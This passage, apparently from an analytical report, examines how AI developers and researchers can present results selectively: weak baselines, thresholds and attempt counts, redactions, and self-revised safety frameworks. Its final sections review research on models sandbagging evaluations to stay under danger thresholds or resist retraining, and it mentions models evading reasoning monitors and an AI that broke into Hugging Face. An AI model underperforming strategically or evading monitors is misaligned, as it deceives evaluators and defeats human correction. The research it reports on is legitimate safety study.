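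Chan doesn't accuse Anthropic of deception. The company used figures its rival had published and mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher ones. Chan had also used all of these models and thought Opus was slightly better, so the comparison, though weak, left readers with roughly the right impression.

A developer can also weaken a comparison by giving competing models less help than its own. In its announcement of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after letting the model reason step by step. It did not let the other models in the chart do the same. Under the method it used for them, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%, so the unequal conditions increased GPT-4o's lead from 0.4 points to 1.9. OpenAI's caption disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o but obscured the difference in treatment.

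Researchers with no product to sell do this too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations describing how fluids move. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the point of a new method is to reach a good enough answer faster. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

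McGreivy and Hakim say a fair comparison uses an efficient standard method and holds either accuracy or running time equal. Suppose a standard method takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the true answer, and a neural network takes one second to get within 5%. The network is 100 times faster, but the standard method might also take only one second to get within 5%. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines mostly on researchers' freedom to choose their comparisons and a general preference for positive results, which would be enough to produce them even if no one set out to mislead.

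### Doctors with and without their books

A developer that compares its system with humans can also decide what resources the humans may use. In 2025 Microsoft tested a medical system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the system emulates a panel of doctors with different approaches to diagnosis. It got 85% of cases right, while 21 British and American doctors got 19.9% right. The doctors were all generalists, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that they had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

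Doctors do not work under such restrictions in practice. There may have been a good reason to bar searching, since the journal has published the cases and a search could turn up the answer. But that reason hardly applies to textbooks or colleagues, and the system imitated a panel while each doctor worked alone.

Microsoft's follow-up, which appeared in Science in October 2026 alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), included a stronger baseline. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives figures for generalists without reference materials and for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet:

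| Comparison | AI | Doctors | AI's lead in points | AI's accuracy as a multiple of doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no reference materials | 85% | 19.9% | 65 | 4.3 |
| 2026, no reference materials | 83% | 22% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, textbooks and internet | 83% | 36% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 1.7 |

Letting doctors look things up closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, a bit under a quarter. The weak baseline in 2025 therefore exaggerated the system's advantage, but the advantage was real. Multiples are much more sensitive to the baseline than point gaps are. The same AI score is almost four times the doctors' accuracy in one row and little more than twice in the next, and the opening sentence of 박's article uses the larger multiple.

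The lead shrinks further on emergency cases because they are more ordinary and doctors are better at them. Doctors could also do better than 36% on the hard cases. 박 relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle such cases in hospitals, whereas the doctors in the study were internists or general practitioners. The obvious comparison for a system that imitates a panel is a panel of specialists, and a lead over generalists doesn't show whether the system would outperform such a panel.

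Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing a comparison that made its own lead smaller. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare, a limit that applies to every row of the table. A hospital study is planned.

### Safety scores without a danger level

Developers sometimes run dangerous-capability tests without stating a threshold. A score alone then can't show whether a model is dangerously capable, and the developer can choose a threshold after seeing the result.

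Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three published test results and concluded that certain models were not too dangerous, but they mostly didn't explain how the one led to the other:

- OpenAI put its o3 model through four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it below the high-risk threshold, though "on the cusp", without saying what result would have put it above.
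- Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave no human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if stronger.
- Anthropic did mention thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4. It mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had called one set of biology tests saturated, and no longer able to rule out dangerous abilities, when it wrote about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic left this out and wrote only that the models were below the threshold. Every statement may have been true, but someone who read only the second report would have trusted the tests more than Anthropic had. Stein-Perlman allows that some such omissions may be justified.

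How many attempts a model gets can matter even more than the threshold. If it succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Either score can fairly describe the model, but only the higher one would cross a threshold of 0.5. A danger threshold is therefore useful only if the developer also fixes the test conditions, including the number of attempts.

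Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because developers publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that such problems occur, but not how often.

A developer can also move a danger level through its choice of statistical method. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether the model could help people create biological weapons, dividing the task into five stages. According to Chan, access to the model improved experts' performance at all five, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate experiments, applied a correction that made the standard for significance five times stricter for each, and reported no significant effect.

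Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs many unrelated experiments will get some lucky results, so the correction lowers the limit to 1% for five experiments. But if all five stages show an improvement at the 3% level, each one now fails, even though five improvements in the same direction are more convincing than one. Chan objects that the stages were parts of a single task. A stricter test makes it harder for a company to claim that its product works, but easier to claim that its product is harmless, because the company then passes by finding no significant effect.

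### Whether newer safety reports do better

Anthropic has become more explicit about its reasoning since 2025. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims that together support the conclusion. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern how much harm known problems could do and whether safeguards would catch the rest. The section also lists ways the argument could be wrong. Critics can at least challenge individual claims, which was difficult with the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised.

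The report also contains bad news, so the company did not publish only flattering facts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a classifier, a filter that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months.

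Numbered claims are not the same as a danger level, though, as the part on automated research shows. METR (2026) judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

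Anthropic had named a threshold in this case, and METR had seen extensive private data. If they could still reasonably disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold, the public has little chance of working it out. According to the commentary on the August report, one reason this is hard to judge is that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't measure how much more it can do, so the conclusion depends more on judgement.

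Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the problem extends beyond one company. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or refute, and the science of measuring the risk of losing control of AI is still young. On this view, it is premature to talk much about auditing, because auditors need claims precise enough to check.

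### What METR learned from withheld examples

METR sometimes sees more than the public does, so its reviews offer a rare check on whether a public report gives the right impression. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

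Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is very direct evidence of selective disclosure, because they could compare the public version with what was left out. However, it concerns one safeguard in one report, and it doesn't show why Anthropic withheld the examples.

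The reviewers also had limited information. They worked only from an internal report written by Anthropic, the company being judged. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits after feedback but changed no conclusions before publication. METR has since obtained much closer access to the company.

### How far secrecy is a defence

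Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A description of how a monitoring system failed could teach an attacker how to get past it, or teach a future model if the description ends up in training data. Protecting trade secrets can also serve safety as well as profit. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research out of concern that the details could speed up other developers, and many people who worry about AI would share that concern.

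Redacting for these reasons doesn't remove good and bad news equally. Evidence that a safeguard works is usually safe to publish, while a detailed account of how it fails often isn't. Evidence that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research is more likely to contain a valuable secret than evidence that it isn't. A company that redacts on both grounds in good faith can therefore make its safeguards look stronger, and its AI less powerful, than they look to its own staff. Readers should adjust for this, as investors do for a company whose forecasts are always too low, but they have no track record from which to estimate the size of the adjustment.

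An evaluator can help by telling readers whether the missing material matters. For its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) also disclosed that it had reviewed a version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained five passages missing from the public version.

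These statements are most useful when they indicate whether the missing information should make a reader more or less worried, as the October review did by describing the monitoring as weaker than it looked. Even then, the reader has to trust the evaluator's interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence from its assessment had several plausible readings, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Cotra thinks safety standards can't be built on this sort of private judgement.

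Secrecy is a poor excuse for other omissions. It can't explain why an announcement compares a new model with a rival's old one. It is also a weak reason for not saying what result would count as dangerous, since a company can state which score would make it add safeguards without revealing a weakness or a training method. Stein-Perlman thinks companies should find it easy to explain their results and say what would change their minds. Publishing a cut-off does have a drawback, because a model with access to it could perform just badly enough to stay below it. But the company could give the figure to an outside evaluator before testing and publish it with the results. This would keep the figure from the model during testing and still prevent the company from choosing it afterwards.

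## Developers that write their own safety thresholds and goals

Publishing a danger threshold in advance constrains a developer only if someone can hold the developer to it, and at present developers mostly hold themselves to it. A company with a safety framework writes the threshold, tests the model, decides whether it has reached the threshold, chooses the safeguards that must follow, and revises the policy when it sees a need. The company can loosen the standard at any of these steps, and rewording the threshold may not be the easiest way to do it.

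Suppose the threshold is 65 and a model scores 63 on a test with a margin of error of 4 points either way. The model's true ability could be as high as 67, so a developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a crossing will add them, while one that waits for proof of a crossing will not. The first developer acts on any score above 61 and the second only on scores above 69, so the burden of proof moves the effective threshold by 8 points without any change to the policy.

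OpenAI and Anthropic both describe themselves as cautious in applying their thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But a company that follows this rule voluntarily can stop doing so.

### Who decides under three frameworks

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). All three companies keep the decisions in-house:

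| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind them | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Who makes the final call on a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the group's advice, with a board committee overseeing them | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
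| How changes appear | New version on or before the day it takes effect, with a changelog | New version with a change log | New version with a list of changes |

Anthropic gives the most detail about oversight. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors, before approving a change to its safety policy. The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers can criticise the company but can't block a release.

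Google DeepMind discloses the least about its internal decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the company doesn't disclose who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that v3.1 was the framework's first update without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead announced it by adding a section to an old blog post. The company probably wasn't trying to hide a weaker standard, because the update mostly made the standard stricter, with better security and a new set of lower thresholds.

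One of Google DeepMind's rules allows the company to change a threshold after a model has reached it. The company sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical ones, as an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company make alerts less sensitive on its own judgement after its own model has triggered one.

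Competitors can also affect the standard. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own model adds little risk. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but its board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in it.

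Other developers can also revise the safety policies they write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published policies. All 12 include a procedure for updating the policy, while eight include conditions for halting development.

### The promise to pause

The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now keeps one list of things it will do regardless of what its competitors do and another of things it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved one safeguard, security strong enough to stop state-backed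 thieves from stealing a model, to the second list.

How much this changed depends on how firm the old promise was, and according to GovAI, that promise always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

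Both the old and the new policy therefore depend on what competitors do, but they start from opposite defaults. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax. It now begins with lighter ones and promises to delay a highly capable model for the sake of stricter ones in two situations: when it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are being careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In those cases the old default favoured strict safeguards and the new one doesn't. (Anthropic added in April that it might still pause in other circumstances.)

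*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that accompanied the policy's rewrite, concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. GovAI adds that the company failed to correct this impression. Anthropic therefore had a reputation for making a firm commitment while keeping the option to abandon it. This would be a problem even if everyone at the company had expected to keep the commitment.

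### The threshold for AI research

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model reached it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3.0 of the policy made the standard easier to meet by removing the lower threshold. It defined the higher one as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

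Anthropic reworded the remaining threshold in April, as described earlier, and again in July. A model now meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Otherwise, the company has to observe or expect

rate of progress ≥ 2 × the larger of (expected rate without AI's help, fastest past rate without AI's help)

and it has to be plausible that automated research is largely responsible. Progress compounds, so doubling it means more than it may seem to. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 in a year, and doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

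The second term inside the brackets matters when progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose models used to improve by at most 10 points a year. New ideas are now harder to find, so models would improve by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but AI keeps the rate at 10. AI has doubled what the rate would have been, but the company hasn't crossed the threshold, which still requires 20 points a year.

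Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate of progress gives no strong reason to expect it. This is a good argument for that purpose. But the company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold, and the lower threshold that might have caught this earlier no longer exists.

Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so the changes didn't keep it below the threshold for long. They may have delayed the declaration, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did. By then, crossing the threshold also committed the company to less. Under version 3.4, it mainly commits Anthropic to a list of safety projects and, in some cases, to an outside review.

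### Whether expensive thresholds discourage honesty

Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite. The first was competition, discussed earlier. The second, by GovAI's account, was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

To see how this works, suppose a developer thinks there is a probability q that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs K in safeguards and delay. Staying quiet costs R if the model really has crossed, whether through harm, lawsuits or lost trust. The developer gains from declaring only if

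q × R > K, or q > K ÷ R

If R is 100 and K is 10, the developer should declare the threshold crossed once it is 10% sure. If K rises to 60, it will want to be 60% sure. Stricter safeguards therefore make a self-interested developer demand more proof, even if the wording of the threshold stays the same.

This matters most when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic reports that it often is. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company says it added the relevant safeguards whenever it was unsure. If so, it resisted the incentive, at least at a level where it considered the burden of the safeguards reasonable.

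The next levels would have been harder to meet. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic had left the safeguards for those levels largely undefined, and in 2025 it had withdrawn a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that might need them. It could therefore have defined the safeguards as whatever it was already able to do. It considered this and declined, on the grounds that defining them "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve" would undermine the spirit of the policy.

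This is a rare case of a developer publicly acknowledging that it could have quietly weakened its own standard. Dropping the requirement openly was more honest, because readers can see that it is gone, whereas an easy standard with an impressive name would have misled them. Either way, the company has less to do. The inequality also suggests that raising R would help, for example by having outsiders check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic didn't rely on this remedy.

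OpenAI provided a test of the argument in August 2026. Its framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level in hacking. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was over the threshold.

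Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20%. So a developer doesn't always keep quiet when a threshold is expensive. But OpenAI's R was unusually high at the time, because another of its unreleased models had just broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

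OpenAI also had some control over K, because it would decide which safeguards were adequate. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

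Critics had anticipated this weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, found the new framework more sensible than the original but objected that it mostly didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

On August 18, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. A developer that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches their limit invites suspicion, though that is also when it learns most about whether the rules work. In this case, OpenAI judged Astra in September by the definition of "Critical" it had published in April 2025, unchanged.

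### GovAI's verdict on the rewrite

The two researchers who reviewed Anthropic's rewrite for GovAI, giving their own views, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they believed a company that won't follow a commitment should say so.

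They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits high risk but justifies the release will not cause the same reaction. They worried less about this than others did, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But a promise can make a company more careful even if the company would probably break it.

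They welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and will discuss gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. But they pointed out that the reports and the company's new safety goals still rely largely on self-reporting, and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. GovAI reports that some others lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and that some argue the old promise was stronger than the company now suggests.

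### Twelve updates to a list of goals

The rewrite also included the safety roadmap mentioned earlier. Its goals aren't binding, and Anthropic describes them as "ambitious, yet achievable". The surest way to make a goal achievable is to make it less ambitious, and only Anthropic knows how hard each goal looked when it was set.

What happened afterwards is easier to follow, because Anthropic (2026) logs every change. The log has 12 entries from April 2 to October 19. The last column of the table classifies each one by its effect on the bar:

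| Date | Goal | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | "Moonshot" security projects | Anthropic chose and began two projects | Completed |
| April 2 | Customer data retention | It finished an internal report | Completed |
| May 5 | Customer data retention | It decided against a follow-up goal | Retired |
| May 5 | Moonshot projects | It moved a deadline from May 15 to September 30 | Loosened |
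| July 8 | Proposals for policymakers | It judged that a published framework met the goal | Completed |
| July 10 | Claude's constitution | It changed when a 90-day deadline starts | Loosened |
| July 29 | Moonshot projects | It corrected a mistyped date | Neutral |
| October 19 | Moonshot projects | It "broadly achieved" both projects | Completed |
| October 19 | General security | It added data centres and computing platforms | Tightened |
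| October 19 | Attacks on its own safeguards | It beat its bug bounty | Completed |
| October 19 | Claude's constitution | It withdrew the goal after the deadline | Retired |
| October 19 | Proposals for policymakers | It set two new goals | Added |

That makes five completed, two loosened, two retired, one tightened, one added and one neutral. A few of these could be classified differently. Anthropic counts the May decision on data retention as a completion, because it had promised only to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It also calls the July change to the constitution goal a clarification.

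Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had promised to update the public version within 90 days of an internal change, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic changed the text on March 1 and deployed such a model on June 1, the deadline would move from May 30 to August 30. The new wording of the promise gives the company more time, though it may be what the company always meant.

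Anthropic's longest delay was to a study of how the company would operate under extreme security, with its networks cut off from the outside. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It said it was moving people to its general security goal, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

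When Anthropic reported on the project in October, it admitted that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the plan, which might make "broadly achieved" look generous. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the earlier wording, shows that the first phase required only an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic had made the inventory and had also built working prototypes, which the first phase did not require. On the day of that report, it added the physical security of data centres to its general security goal.

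The second project was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular model. Anthropic built the prototype it had promised, but replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The new name also covers methods that provide weaker evidence than a proof.

The clearest shortfall is the alignment goal that Anthropic retired. By October 1, Anthropic was supposed to be checking its training data against the constitution and thoroughly testing its own arguments that its models were safe. It published some tests, though "not as extensively" as it had intended. It stopped the routine check of training data because the check had found nothing that its other reviews missed. Eighteen days after the deadline, it withdrew the goal and is now considering which goals would be most useful for alignment. Stopping a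 redundant check is reasonable, but redundancy doesn't explain the missing tests. The log would be more informative if it classed the testing part of the goal as missed.

Anthropic met its red-teaming goal 87 days early. Its automated system tried to get past three generations of filters against biological weapons, using the same eight questions as the bug bounty. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. The result is convincing for the filters and questions tested, but the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

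Finishing early could mean that the target was too easy. When Anthropic set the target, it was only moderately confident of success and called the work a research problem whose progress was hard to predict. That could have been honest caution or an attempt to keep expectations low.

The same difficulty affects the whole log. Anthropic has promised to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it, so any loosened goal needs a different explanation, which the company writes itself. A team that had fallen behind could have written the same May entry as a team that had found something better to do. The log also can't show which goals the company considered and rejected as too hard, and it would be easiest to lower a standard at that stage.

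Some goals are also hard to fail. One of the two added in October, due on January 15, 2027, requires the company to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one, so the company would fail only if it published neither.

### Laws that hold developers to their own promises

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all call on frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If such a rule also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, it can reward modest promises. Suppose two companies' safeguards each stop 95% of attacks, but one company promised to stop 99% and the other 90%. Only the first has broken its framework, though the public is equally safe with both. The first company then has an incentive to lower its promise to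 90% the next year.

Rules in California, New York and the EU mostly specify which subjects developers must address, rather than setting a minimum level of safety. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers matters such as how they define their thresholds, reduce risks and protect their models from theft, but the developers choose the thresholds. New York's act, as amended, takes much the same approach. The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. It names four risks that developers must assess, but it asks developers to define their own risk tiers and explain what level of risk they consider acceptable.

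OpenAI's case shows that listing a risk in a code can lead a developer to address it without leading the developer to define risk tiers for it. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found its reasons unconvincing. But harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU code, so OpenAI included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The document describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

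OpenAI (2026) keeps this legal document separate from the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has made a similar split, while Google DeepMind appears to use one framework for both. The GovAI commentary on Google DeepMind considers separate documents unnecessary. However, separate documents may reduce a company's incentive to promise less, because it can put ambitious goals in the voluntary document with less fear that missing one will break the law. But the company can also weaken the voluntary document more freely.

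There is little evidence so far that these laws have made any developer less ambitious. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after California's law took effect, but the reasons it gave were competition, unclear evidence and slow government action, not legal liability.

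## AI systems that underperform or misstate their own abilities

Every capability threshold depends on a test, and the model itself produces the answers that testers score. A model that holds back can therefore stay under a threshold without anyone touching the developer's policy. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues gave sandbagging its usual definition in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. "Strategic" implies that the low score serves some purpose, and for a model there are at least three candidates:

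- Staying under a threshold. A model that looks harmless may get released, or get released with lighter safeguards.
- Avoiding change. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may retrain the model to remove it, and a low score would prevent that.
- Keeping expectations low. A poor score now makes a later one look better, which is the ratchet effect.

Researchers can test whether a motive makes a model underperform by telling it that a high score will have some consequence and seeing whether its score falls. They have done this with threats of non-deployment and of retraining. No one appears to have tested whether a model will underperform to keep later expectations low. Researchers could easily test this by telling some models that today's score sets tomorrow's pass mark, telling others that the pass mark is fixed, and comparing their scores. For now, there is evidence of this behavior,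 known as the ratchet effect, in workers and managers but not in AI systems.

### How much the researchers supplied

What an experiment shows about a model's motives depends on what the model was told. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's question) told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it answered correctly under other instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively, but the motive in this case came from the people who wrote the prompt.

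In the other experiment, researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning stated that it needed to underperform. As described, nobody told the model to do badly, so it worked out that a low score served its goal. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the cut-off, which a model outside the laboratory would have to get from somewhere else.

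Some experiments give the model both a motive to underperform and an instruction to do so. *Propensities Please* (2026) labels harmless questions as part of a fictional test of dangerous abilities. The system prompt warns that the developer will modify a model that scores too high so that it can no longer help users, and it instructs the model to underperform covertly. This combines the motives of staying under a threshold and avoiding modification. It is a reasonable way to create a sandbagging model for testing detection methods, but a low score would mostly show that the model follows instructions.

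Models that say they will underperform don't always score low. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of an evaluation can lower the performance of models not trained to deceive. On coding tasks, though, models wrote in their reasoning that they would deliberately underperform and then produced correct code.

### Holding back to resist training

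*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether models can underperform to avoid being changed by training. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use this method to teach models new skills and to find out how dangerous a model could become, but it can only reinforce what the model tries.

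Suppose training compares attempts in groups of 16. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 81% of groups will contain at least one success for training to reinforce. If the chance is 0.1%, only 1.6% will. A model that almost never shows an ability can therefore go through a lot of training without the ability emerging, and the developer may conclude that the model lacks it.

Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to underperform on particular tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability with reinforcement learning. On one set of programming tasks, the model continued to underperform for more than 500 training steps. When the researchers instructed the same model to underperform, instead of training it to, reinforcement learning restored its full performance within 100 steps. The model had more difficulty underperforming throughout training on tasks that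 gave partial credit, because some attempts always scored slightly higher than others.

These models were also fairly easy to catch because they explained their strategy in their written reasoning, where an automated monitor could read it. Training on correct examples, which doesn't rely on the model's own attempts, raised accuracy on one biology test from 80% to 98% in ten steps.

The researchers then told leading models without such training that a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt also supplied a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only minimal information about the training, models mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. Avoiding harm isn't one of the three motives above, but it produces the same misleadingly low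 score.

In a more realistic version, 12 models had to learn about their training from files they found while working. An AI judge classed 23.3% of the responses as attempts to resist training when the files gave full information, and 17.9% when they gave the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but lack a natural tendency to do it. I find 17.9% a bit high for that conclusion, but the files still described the training, some models did this far more than others, and the figure depends on one AI judge's reading of the models' reasoning. The study offers no clear case of resistance by models left entirely to themselves.

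### An auditing game with five models

An evaluator who sees a low score has to decide whether the model can't do the task or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current methods distinguish the two. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, split into a red team that built five models and a blue team that had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

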